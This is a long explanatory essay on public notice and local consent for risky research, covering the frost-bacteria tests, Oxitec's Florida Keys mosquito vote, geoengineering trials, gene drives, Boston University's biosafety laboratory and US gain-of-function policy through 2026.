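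Water on a leaf can stay liquid several degrees below freezing if ice crystals have nothing to form on. Two common species of *Pseudomonas* bacteria make a protein on which ice forms readily, according to the EPA (1985). Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for that protein. He planned to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants so that they would occupy the leaves before the natural bacteria arrived. The aim was to block frost down to 23 degrees Fahrenheit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State*.

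A small fraction of wild *Pseudomonas* lack the ice-forming protein, so the altered ones looked fairly harmless. Critics answered that nobody had ever sprayed a field with such bacteria. Ice-forming bacteria may also help start rain, so the critics worried about what would happen if the altered kind displaced them over a large area.

NIH approved Lindow's test in June 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984. In February 1985 an appeals court held that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to prepare an environmental impact statement, as ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) records. The court required the agency to explain its reasoning about environmental risk before approving the test, which gave opponents something specific to challenge. It did not find the bacteria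 dangerous or give people near the field a vote.

Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that had licensed the process, needed a permit from the EPA, which treated the bacteria as a pesticide. The company received one in November 1985 and chose a strawberry plot in Monterey County. It did not consult local officials or announce a precise date for the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The EPA had not visited the site before concluding that it was remote. County officials said it was within half a mile of homes. "The EPA approved this with their eyes closed," Glenn Church, a resident, told the county's Board of Supervisors, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*. The supervisors temporarily banned the test in February 1986 and extended the ban in March.

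By then it had come out that the company's staff had injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland laboratory without a permit. The EPA suspended the company's permit and proposed $20,000 in fines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. The company settled for $13,000, but the wait of about another year for permission probably hurt it more. People who lived and worked around the roof had received no notice, and the rooftop trial made it much harder to argue that Monterey's residents should have trusted the company.

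The company then moved the test to Contra Costa County. EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* recounts that the company's scientists sprayed a small strawberry plot there on April 24, 1987, shortly after a state judge dismissed the last legal objections. Vandals had pulled up many of the plants the night before, and staff replanted them. Hundreds of reporters and protesters came. Five days later, Lindow finally planted his potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, and The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist* reports that no demonstrators turned up. Neither test caused any known harm.

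Monterey County used its power to refuse the experiment, but this moved the experiment to a different set of neighbours. Lindow waited nearly four years between his first approval and his test on a small plot of potatoes. Secrecy seems to explain much of the trouble in Monterey, but not all of Lindow's delay, since the lawsuit concerned NIH's review. Another biotechnology firm later asked federal agencies to help design its field tests, briefed local politicians and held town meetings.

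Other releases attracted little attention. While the bacteria tests were stalled, researchers planted a handful of genetically altered crops "without fanfare" and injected pigs with a live altered vaccine, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the future*. Ecologists worried more about microbes.

### The Florida Keys ballot

Monterey's supervisors decided for the whole county. Florida officials put the question to a vote in 2016 and had to choose which voters to include.

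Oxitec, a British biotechnology company, had been trying since 2009 to test a genetically modified version of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika, in the Florida Keys. The company planned to release males, which do not bite, to mate with wild females. The offspring would inherit a gene that killed them young, so the population would shrink if enough wild females mated with the released males. Oxitec and the local mosquito control district chose Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people a mile east of Key West, as the test site.

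The district's board put a non-binding question on the November ballot. Key Haven's voters were asked about "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven using genetically modified mosquitoes", as quoted in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). Voters in the rest of Monroe County saw a similar question. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the results:

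| Voters | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 35% |
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% |

Key Haven voters cast 643 votes, about 1.6 percent of the county's total. The county approved the trial by a majority of 6,306, so a unanimous vote against it in Key Haven would not have changed the countywide result. The choice of which result to count would therefore have determined the outcome.

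There is a reasonable case for each. *Aedes aegypti* rarely flies more than a few hundred yards, so any unexpected effect would have fallen mainly on Key Haven. But infected people carry dengue and Zika between islands, so a successful trial might have helped the whole county, and if every small neighbourhood had a veto, the district might never have found a site. Most people in the county, however, had no reason to expect a release near their own homes, because Key Haven was the only site proposed, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would have voted on a release in their own street.

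The board still had the final decision, WLRN (2016) reported on election night. Medical Xpress' *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika* (2016) reported that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, was pleased with the county's vote, thought Key Haven's residents had received bad information about safety, and expected the board to approve a trial elsewhere. The board did, and in 2021 Oxitec released a newer strain, in which only the female offspring die, on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key.

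Key Haven's residents had no legal power to refuse the trial, but they kept it away from their homes. Residents of the other three islands had prior notice and could speak at the board's meetings, but they never had their own vote. The county's vote, five years earlier, was about a different insect.

### A balloon in Sweden and a ship in Alameda

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere or spraying sea salt to brighten clouds over the ocean. Small tests of these methods are much less likely than a reactor to hurt anybody nearby. People have objected mostly to what the research might lead to.

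In 2021 a Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to fly a balloon from a space centre near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. The first flight would only have tested the equipment, and a later one would have released a small amount of mineral dust. The Saami Council, which represents organizations of the region's Indigenous Sámi people, objected that the project had arranged the launch without talking to them, and it also opposed the technology itself. The council had no legal veto, but the project's advisory committee recommended a delay so that the researchers could consult people in Sweden, and the organizers called off the flight. Harvard ended the whole project in 2024.

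David Keith, a physicist who had helped lead the project, later said that if controversial research needs large-scale consensus first, "I think that means we don't research topics". He has a point, because the Sámi were being asked to accept a test flight that would have released nothing, and a group that rejects a technology altogether is unlikely to approve any first step towards it. But the organizers could have approached the Sámi before choosing a launch site without needing a consensus.

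A few weeks after Harvard gave up, a team led by the University of Washington tried a different method in California. On April 2, 2024, an engineer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier moored at Alameda on San Francisco Bay, switched on a machine resembling a snow maker. It sprayed a mist of salt particles hundreds of feet through the air, as Flavelle reported in *Warming is Getting Worse*. The organizers had closely guarded the details because they feared critics would try to stop them, according to an extract from the same newspaper report, published by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago.

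The museum ship's managers knew about the machine. The team had also filed a weather modification form with federal regulators, according to Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere*. But Alameda's mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned of the experiment from the newspaper.

City staff halted the work in May, saying that the ship's lease allowed only museum activities. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June all five council members voted to keep the experiment from resuming. The team had planned to spray for months but had sprayed for only about 20 minutes. Alameda could refuse largely because it was the ship's landlord. If the team had rented a private pier, the council might have needed a different legal basis.

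#### What the records showed

In July 2025, *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) described more than 400 documents that Hiar's news organization had obtained from the university. In an August 2023 text message, sent before a meeting with the ship's officials, an unnamed sender recommended getting help with an air quality review but said "I'd avoid scaring them overly". The sender wanted the officials to assume that the experiment would go ahead. That November, a communications strategist told the team not to mention Alameda to a visiting radio reporter. The radio network later said that the researchers had discussed Alameda with the reporter anyway, and the story ran five months later.

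After the controversy began, a team member suggested paying to keep the museum closed during tests, "to give us some breathing space". A colleague warned that this might make the community angrier.

The records also included a 2023 research plan, part of a funding request, for a test over 3,900 square miles of ocean. The test would have gone ahead only if the Alameda work succeeded. The plan predicted cloud changes "readily detectable from space". Michael Brune, an environmentalist who lives in Alameda and had attended a demonstration on the ship, did not know about the larger test until Hiar's organization contacted him.

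Sarah Doherty, who leads the university's programme, conceded in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025) that the team "waited too long to share information". She said they had chosen a museum so that local people could watch and ask questions. She categorically denied that they were working towards the larger experiment, and said Hiar had combined hypothetical descriptions, based on published papers, with unrelated meetings about observing the atmosphere.

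Her denial may be accurate about the meetings. It is harder to accept that the larger test was merely hypothetical, because the team had described it to a possible funder as the next stage, although researchers often propose work they never carry out. Daniele Visioni, a Cornell atmospheric scientist, thought even the larger test was unlikely to alter the weather, but he considered it unwise to guard the plans so closely.

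The team had some reason to fear publicity. Geoengineering attracts conspiracy theories, and in 2025 Florida banned the release of chemicals meant to affect the weather or the climate. But by waiting to tell the public, the researchers gave their critics a second complaint, about the lack of notice. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs Cambridge University's Centre for Climate Repair, contrasted Alameda with cloud-brightening work over the Great Barrier Reef and ice-thickening tests in northern Canada, where local and Indigenous groups take part in the research. In Britain, ARIA, a government research agency that funds work on climate cooling, has said that engagement will come before any outdoor experiment. Someone who asked for its plans under information law complained that the agency had given no mechanism or timetable for that engagement.

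### Gene drives and notice before laboratory work

The researchers in California, Florida and Sweden could all have given useful notice shortly before testing outdoors. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that for one technology, notice at that stage would be too late.

*Harnessing gene drive* (Min, Smidler and colleagues, 2017) points out that changing an animal's genes in the laboratory usually reduces its ability to reproduce in the wild, so the change tends to die out after an escape. An animal also passes a given copy of a gene to only about half of its young. A gene drive lets a change spread despite both obstacles. The researcher inserts the chosen gene along with the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. If a mosquito inherits this package from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut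 by copying the package into the gap. The mosquito then has two copies and passes one to nearly all its young, up to 99 percent in laboratory experiments.

The effect compounds quickly. Suppose that 1 percent of the chromosomes in a population carry a perfect drive that does the animals no harm. An animal can pass on the old version only if it inherited the old version from both parents, so the share of old chromosomes is squared in each generation:

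0.99 → 0.98 → 0.96 → 0.92 → ...

After nine generations, the share without the drive is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6 percent. The drive would be at more than 99 percent, while an ordinary harmless gene would still be at around 1 percent. Real drives do worse, because they often weaken the animal and because some chromosomes mutate so that CRISPR no longer recognizes them, but a few escaped mosquitoes could still matter a great deal.

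Esvelt was among the first to see that CRISPR made such drives practical. In 2014 he and his colleagues wrote in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* that technologies with this much influence on the public "demand societal review and consent". His practical proposal was narrower, that scientists publish their plans before starting experiments so that other scientists and the public could check them. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution* (2016), he questioned whether scientists have any right to run an experiment when a mistake "affects the whole world".

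Esvelt has two reasons for wanting gene drive plans published before the work begins. The first is safety, because an outsider who reads a plan might notice poor containment before it leads to an accident. The second is choice. In *How transparent should gene drive research be?* (2018), he compared drives with medicines. Companies can develop a drug in secret without taking away anyone's freedom because patients can decline it later, but residents cannot decline a change to every mosquito in their area. By the time a finished insect exists, its designers have already made many of the decisions that residents might have wanted to influence. He cites a project to make wild mice on islands resistant to tick-borne disease, which does not use a gene drive. Town meetings there led to several changes in the design.

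Scientists are reluctant to publish plans that competitors could copy. Esvelt therefore wanted journals, funders and universities to reward disclosure, and he proposed using patents to make it compulsory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop gene spills before they happen* (2016). Fil Randazzo, an officer at the Gates Foundation, which funds gene drive research, doubted that every idea could go to "some kind of Web vote". But Esvelt was asking researchers to disclose their plans in advance, not to get permission for them.

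Esvelt also made a calculation in favour of openness. Suppose a drive could prevent half of all malaria, or roughly 100 million cases a year, and secrecy created a 1 percent chance that public anger would delay it by ten years. The expected cost is:

100 million × 10 years × 0.01 = 10 million cases

About 25,000 of those would be fatal. But 1 percent of ten years is only about five weeks, so if openness itself delayed the drive by longer than that, the same figures would favour secrecy. Esvelt offered 1 percent as a low figure, and the experience in Alameda suggests that the real chance of a backlash is much higher. Still, this makes his case depend on how long consultation takes, unlike his argument about choice.

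Physical precautions could replace some of the public notice. A laboratory can work where escaped insects would find no mates, or design a gene drive that cannot spread far. These measures deal with accidents better than a notice on a web page, which few of the people who might be affected would read, but they give those people no influence over the design.

### Field projects up to 2026

By August 2025, no developer had permission for a field trial of gene-drive mosquitoes (Lanzaro and Kormos, 2025, *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*). Lanzaro and Kormos work on a University of California project that hopes to run one in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off West Africa. They blame the delay on overlapping guidelines, confusion over who has authority, and advisers who treat a small, contained trial like a release across the continent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year,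 so a long delay could lead to many deaths. Their complaint is strongest when the delay comes from an international meeting that doesn't represent the people who would live near the trial.

Local agreement has not been enough to protect a project either. Target Malaria, a research group supported by the Gates Foundation, wanted to release mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that produce almost exclusively male offspring but do not carry a gene drive. It reported that two national agencies, an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites had all agreed (Target Malaria, 2025). On August 11, 2025, researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The government then ended all of the project's work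 in the country and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News, 2025). A national coalition of campaigners had strongly criticized the release.

Unlike the team in Alameda, the researchers had asked for permission before starting. The village agreed, but the state refused. The opposite had happened in the Florida Keys, where the larger group agreed and the smaller one refused.

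Esvelt and the developers now disagree about what kind of drive to test. He favours drives that spread only when carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so that the drive dies out if only a few carriers stray. Such a drive would probably stay near the place where residents had accepted it. Lanzaro and Kormos, in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (2025), replied that eliminating malaria across Africa this way would cost too much. They would rather test a drive that can spread from small numbers, on remote islands whose mosquitoes do not mix with others. The island would make the trial safer, but if the trial succeeded, it would lead to an insect meant to cross borders.

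In Tanzania, the Transmission Zero project has bred modified mosquitoes that block the malaria parasite, working entirely inside a contained laboratory. Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* says that more research is needed before field trials. The project's partners held a symposium in Arusha in June 2026 on their scientific progress and possible field sites, according to the Ifakara Health Institute's *Ifakara, partners discuss progress in gene drive research for malaria control* (2026).

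*Reinventing malaria control* (2026) considers it effectively impossible to obtain informed consent from everyone in a release area, so governments or communities would have to agree on their behalf. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* (August 2026) supports African research but raises the question of what happens if the insects enter countries that never consented. In October, the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). Lanzaro and Kormos expect the first trial to depend on one country's leaders being willing to go first.

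## High-containment laboratories and gain-of-function research, 2001 to 2026

High-containment laboratories are built to keep organisms in, whereas Lindow and Oxitec intended theirs to live outdoors. A laboratory's neighbours are therefore at risk only if a filter, a wall or a member of staff fails. After someone posted anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people, the federal government responded by funding more of these laboratories, including some in cities.

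American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which resemble the P1 to P4 scale of 1976:

- Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill.
- Level 2 is for moderate hazards, such as salmonella.
- Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in.
- Level 4 is for exotic and often fatal microbes that usually have no vaccine or treatment. Staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

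Biosafety levels reflect the danger to laboratory workers better than the danger to the surrounding city. Work with Ebola requires level 4 because the virus kills so many of the people it infects, but it spreads mainly through direct contact with bodily fluids. Work with the SARS coronavirus and the 1918 influenza virus, which spread through the air, requires only level 3.

### A level 4 laboratory in Boston

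In 2002 a panel of scientists told the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, that the country had too few laboratories at levels 3 and 4. On September 30, 2003, the institute awarded construction money to eleven research institutions, two of which would build level 4 laboratories, according to NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). Boston University, one of the two, received $128 million and chose a site beside its medical campus in the South End, close to Roxbury, a poor and crowded part of the city. Miller reported in *Sparks fly on Boston lab plan* that the mayor and the governor supported the plan, a Roxbury residents' group opposed it, and hundreds of local scientists took sides.

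Residents had notice of the building years before any dangerous microbe could arrive there, but no power to refuse the building. Federal and state law required environmental reviews. The federal review considered a complete failure of containment in the level 4 rooms and found the risk to the community negligible. A state official certified the state review in August 2004.

### Three infections and a late announcement

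By then, two researchers in another of the university's buildings had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease that people usually get from animals. The form that attacks the lungs can kill 30 to 60 percent of untreated patients. Barry (2005) reported the findings of the city's investigation in *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers*.

Researchers at Boston University were working on a tularaemia vaccine. They thought they had a weakened strain that had never been known to make anyone ill, so they handled it at biosafety level 2. But a vial that arrived from the University of Nebraska in April 2004 also contained a virulent strain, which required level 3. Two of the researchers fell ill in May and a third in September. They went to three places for treatment, where doctors gave them antibiotics without recognising the disease, and all three recovered. In October,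 DNA tests showed differences between stocks of bacteria that should have been identical. Boston University told the Boston Public Health Commission on November 10.

The public learned of the tularemia cases on January 18, 2005, sixty-nine days later. Earlier that month, the city's zoning commission had approved Boston University's new BSL-4 laboratory. Kittredge reported in *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny* that some critics accused the authorities of withholding the news until the public hearings were over. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*, officials kept quiet because tularemia does not pass from person to person.

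Barry found that the outbreak never threatened the general public. Residents did not need to protect themselves, which was a fair medical reason for not alerting them. But they were also taking part in a decision about whether the same university should handle Ebola, and its safety record was relevant to that decision, whether or not anybody meant to hide it.

The delay inside the university did more harm. Barry concluded that better health monitoring would probably have revealed the first two cases sooner and might have prevented the third. Of 25 researchers who counted bacterial colonies, only eight said they always used a safety cabinet. The university's biosafety committee had reviewed the research on paper, but it could not tell from that what people did at the bench, and it "was not able to ensure compliance" with laboratory procedures.

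The city said it would make laboratories monitor and report illness among their staff, train members of biosafety committees, and assign a health worker to watch the laboratories that used the most dangerous organisms.

### The lawsuits and the risk assessment

Residents sued in state court in 2005 and, joined by public interest groups, in federal court in 2006. They argued that officials had understated the danger and ignored other sites. In the summer of 2006 a state judge overturned the state's certificate, and the highest court in Massachusetts later upheld the ruling. State officials then asked for at least one more worst-case scenario, suggesting SARS or Ebola, and for a comparison with a less crowded site, while construction continued.

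NIH published a new draft assessment in 2007, comparing the South End with a suburban and a rural site. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises governments on science, to review it. In a letter that November, the National Research Council (2007) replied that the draft was "not sound and credible".

The main problem was the choice of diseases. NIH had modelled four, including Ebola and Rift Valley fever, and assumed that they would hardly spread between people. It had also taken little account of how many more people someone meets in a city. If each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, an outbreak dies out in central Boston as it does in a New Hampshire village, so the model could show very little about whether Boston was a worse place for the laboratory. The Research Council's committee wanted NIH to consider influenza, SARS and plague, which researchers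 might also handle in the building's level 3 rooms.

NIH had chosen its scenarios partly from what residents said at three public meetings. The committee praised it for listening, but thought this had apparently led NIH to choose diseases unsuited to answering the state's question. The residents had good reason to ask about Ebola, but NIH was responsible for adding diseases more likely to cause an epidemic. NIH's lawyers stopped its scientists from answering the committee's questions in open session. The committee stressed that it was criticising the analysis and had not found the laboratory dangerous, and it said the risk might be low at all three sites.

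NIH started again with a panel of 16 outside experts. The final version, in July 2012, ran to 2,717 pages and covered 13 pathogens. *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*, a statement by the university's lawyer, records that in September 2010 the Research Council's committee still could not endorse the work, but in December 2011 it decided that NIH needed no more of its advice.

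By Jaffe's account, the disease most likely to pass from an infected person to somebody else was plague, once in 518 to 18,000 years. NIH expected the building to last fifty years, so the chance over its lifetime is:

- at the low end, 50 ÷ 18,000, or about 0.3 percent
- at the high end, 50 ÷ 518, or a little over 9 percent after allowing for the small chance of more than one such event

NIH concluded that such an infection was unlikely, which is true even at the high end. It also deliberately used high estimates where the data were poor. Still, a resident told "one chance in eleven" might have reacted differently from one told "extremely low".

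In September 2013 a federal judge, Patti Saris, ruled for NIH. She pointed out that the Boston area already had eleven level 3 laboratories, and that all the highly contagious airborne diseases in the assessment were level 3 diseases. Level 4 rooms took up 13 percent of the new building but drew nearly all the public concern. Jaffe used this contrast to argue against a proposed city ban on level 4 research, which never took effect. The contrast is also a reason to ask why the existing level 3 laboratories had received so much less attention.

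The building cost $200 million in federal money and stood mostly empty after its completion in 2008, including during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Level 3 work began in January 2014. The Boston Public Health Commission gave the last approval for level 4 on December 6, 2017, a little over fourteen years after the award, and research on Ebola followed in 2018. The Boston Globe's *Research On the World’s Deadliest Microbes will soon begin* (2017) reported more than 50 permits and approvals.

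The neighbours never had a right of consent, but level 4 research could not start without approval from the city's health commission. A committee of experts and residents advised the commission. The residents' lawsuits delayed the laboratory and led to a much better risk assessment, but did not change the laboratory's location.

### The hybrid coronavirus of 2022

The next public dispute about the building concerned its level 3 rooms. In October 2022 a team led by the virologist Mohsan Saeed posted a study of why the omicron variant of the Covid virus caused milder disease than earlier variants. The team had made a hybrid of omicron and the original virus and given it to a kind of mouse that is very sensitive to Covid. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice, the original virus killed all of them, and omicron killed none.

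The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain. The university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus, so the study was not gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, disagreed, but noted that the term covers many harmless experiments. Much of this argument was about which parent virus to compare the hybrid with, since it was milder than one and deadlier than the other, at least in mice.

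Two local bodies, the university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission, had approved the research. CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* reported that the commission had approved a protocol submitted in March 2020. Scientists did not identify omicron until November 2021, so the protocol could not have mentioned the variant unless the team later amended it. After the uproar, the commission reviewed the paperwork to check that the work had followed it.

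NIAID had not known about the hybrid. Emily Erbelding, one of its directors, said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plan in advance and could have sent it to a federal review panel, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* reported that the original grant application had not specified the work.

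The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not have to tell NIAID. The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, conceded that "it is a murky world" (quoted in Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*). The paper had acknowledged five NIH grants. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, argued in a letter to NIH that the team should not have cited three of them, because the study was outside their scope. One of the three had funded the development of a method that the team later reused, and the other two had funded equipment that it used.

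The letter may well be right about the grants, but the duty to tell the federal government about the virus then depended on which account had paid for the experiment, even though the source of funding doesn't change how dangerous a hybrid is. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, thought the risk was low because the virus circulating in people had already evolved well beyond both parent strains. Several biosecurity specialists told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the study should still have had a stricter review.

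The city knew something about the work before it began, but the federal funder did not, and most residents learned of it from a sensational headline. The biosafety committee and the health commission could have published a short description beforehand. Reporters could then have checked the tabloid's account against it.

### Federal policy from the ferret experiments to 2024

The review that the Boston team skipped originated in a dispute about influenza. In 2011 the public learned that two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had already made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A federal advisory board asked journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Influenza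 researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework called P3CO. Agencies were to flag grant applications that might produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, and a panel in the department would weigh the risks and benefits before the work was funded.

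The panel met in secret, and the department did not publish the reviewers' names or their reasons. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved two projects by leaders of the original ferret experiments. The department had not announced either approval. Zimmer and Mueller found that NIH had sent only three studies to the panel by October 2022. The Food and Drug Administration had itself decided that its hybrid coronavirus study fell outside the framework, partly because its scientists did not aim to make the virus more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, replied that research likely to enhance such a pathogen needs review whatever the researchers intend.

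This arrangement was weaker than nuclear licensing, for which Congress had required the reactor safety committee to publish its reports since 1957. Outsiders could not tell whether three referrals meant that dangerous proposals were rare or that agencies were failing to recognise them.

Covid made the argument more bitter. Some people believe the pandemic began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, while several published studies point to an animal market there. In 2024 the government issued a policy that combined two overlapping sets of rules and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for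 research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. The officials missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. Earlier rules mostly required extra review, but this policy bans federal funding for any experiment that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. It covers all biological agents rather than a fixed list.

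If an experiment might meet that definition but probably does not, a single independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. The panel must supply its members' names, declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These requirements partly address the complaints about the 2017 framework, but a yearly report may come out long after an experiment has started, and the panel can leave out information that might compromise security, safety or business secrets. Under the policy, the panel should include experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement and ethics, but the policy does not reserve a place for the public.

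The policy also partly addresses the problem that the Boston study exposed. Universities with federal funding must now tell their main federal funder once a year about potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that somebody else pays for. The funder may treat the information as commercially confidential, so this requirement informs the government but not the neighbours. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, organizations that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping their work would need a new law.

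Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch said the policy might be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The definition also does not specify which parent to compare a hybrid with, so the argument in Boston could easily happen again.

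Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the panel and until mid-November to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place.

### State bans

Florida went further in 2023 and prohibited any research in the state that was reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funded it. Wisconsin legislators proposed a ban the same year, but it did not pass. It would have affected the university where one of the ferret teams worked.

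A state ban is a collective refusal, like Monterey County's vote against the frost bacteria, and it covers privately funded research, which the federal policy does not. But it protects residents much less than Monterey's did, because an influenza virus that escaped in another state could reach Florida within days, while a strawberry plot in another county would have had little effect on people in Monterey.

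### Whether biosafety committees inform the public

For most American experiments on altered microbes, the local biosafety committee is still the body most likely to know about the work in advance. In 1977, Cambridge's citizens insisted that such committees include outsiders. There are now thousands of these committees, and the little evidence on how well they inform the public is mostly discouraging. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. It reported that many sent little of use or had rarely met.

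Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that each institution interprets federal policy for itself, with no standard procedure for reviewing an experiment. The biosafety officer's job has no agreed definition and is often badly paid and hard to fill. They also found little public information about which institutions do research that could be misused.

In its *Implementation Update* of March 28, 2025, NIH said it expects institutions to post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025. According to National Jewish Health's *IBC Minutes and Rosters Memorandum*, a copy of NIH's instructions, institutions can redact some material, and people must still request older minutes.

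The rule has changed what at least one committee writes down. In August 2025, members at a San Diego research institute agreed to record a summary of each project, its risks, the staff's training and the biosafety level (SDBRI, 2025). That day they also approved the minutes of the previous December's meeting, eight months after it was held. Under the rule, institutions need not post minutes until the committee has approved them, so a neighbour may be able to read about an experiment only after it has begun.

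Few people may be trying to follow these committees, either. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025), from a one-hour online meeting in July, records that no member of the public had asked to attend. Two committees cannot represent thousands, and a routine meeting may not need an audience. But minutes posted on a university website are not much more likely to reach residents than Harvard's classified advertisement was in 1976.

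The 2026 policy requires a second kind of local committee for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. It must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. NIH has required outside members on ordinary biosafety committees since 1978, but the 2026 policy only encourages institutions to include people from the local community on the new committee, which reviews the riskiest work. The policy also suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive material.

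### Consent and disclosure when the risk is a pandemic

Critics of this research argue that even if institutions sought local consent, residents would have no authority to accept the risk for everyone exposed to it. The tularemia infections could not spread beyond the laboratory's staff, but an outbreak of an influenza virus that passes easily between people could start in Boston and kill people in Lagos and Lima. The same objection applies to consent from a biosafety committee, the city's health commission and, strictly speaking, the US government.

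Some critics conclude that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments, which is close to the reasoning behind the 2026 funding ban. Others would allow a few that have a strong justification. In 2022 Lipsitch and his colleagues asked the government to require real, practical benefits and to reject unsupported claims about them.

Defenders answer that studying how viruses change helps scientists prepare vaccines and recognise new threats. Delaying this research can also harm people, including people in Lagos. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, told Zimmer and Mueller that researchers mainly wanted to know what paperwork to fill out so they could get on with helping the public. Infection Control Today (2026) quoted one critic of the new federal panel who wanted to know "who chooses who sits at the table". Both sides could fairly ask this, because a panel of virologists and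 a panel of their opponents would probably reach different decisions on the same proposal.

Defenders also raise serious objections to telling the public more. A detailed protocol could help someone make a weapon, and a list of names and rooms could help a thief or expose staff to harassment. Virologists received many threats during the Covid pandemic. The Boston risk assessment kept its analysis of possible attacks secret for similar reasons.

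These are good reasons to withhold methods, security arrangements and the names of junior staff, but much weaker reasons to conceal that an experiment is planned, what kind of pathogen it involves, its biosafety level, and why reviewers approved it. The 1995 radiation committee also distinguished between hiding a risk and hiding the technical means. Boston published more than 2,700 pages about its laboratory without releasing the security analysis.

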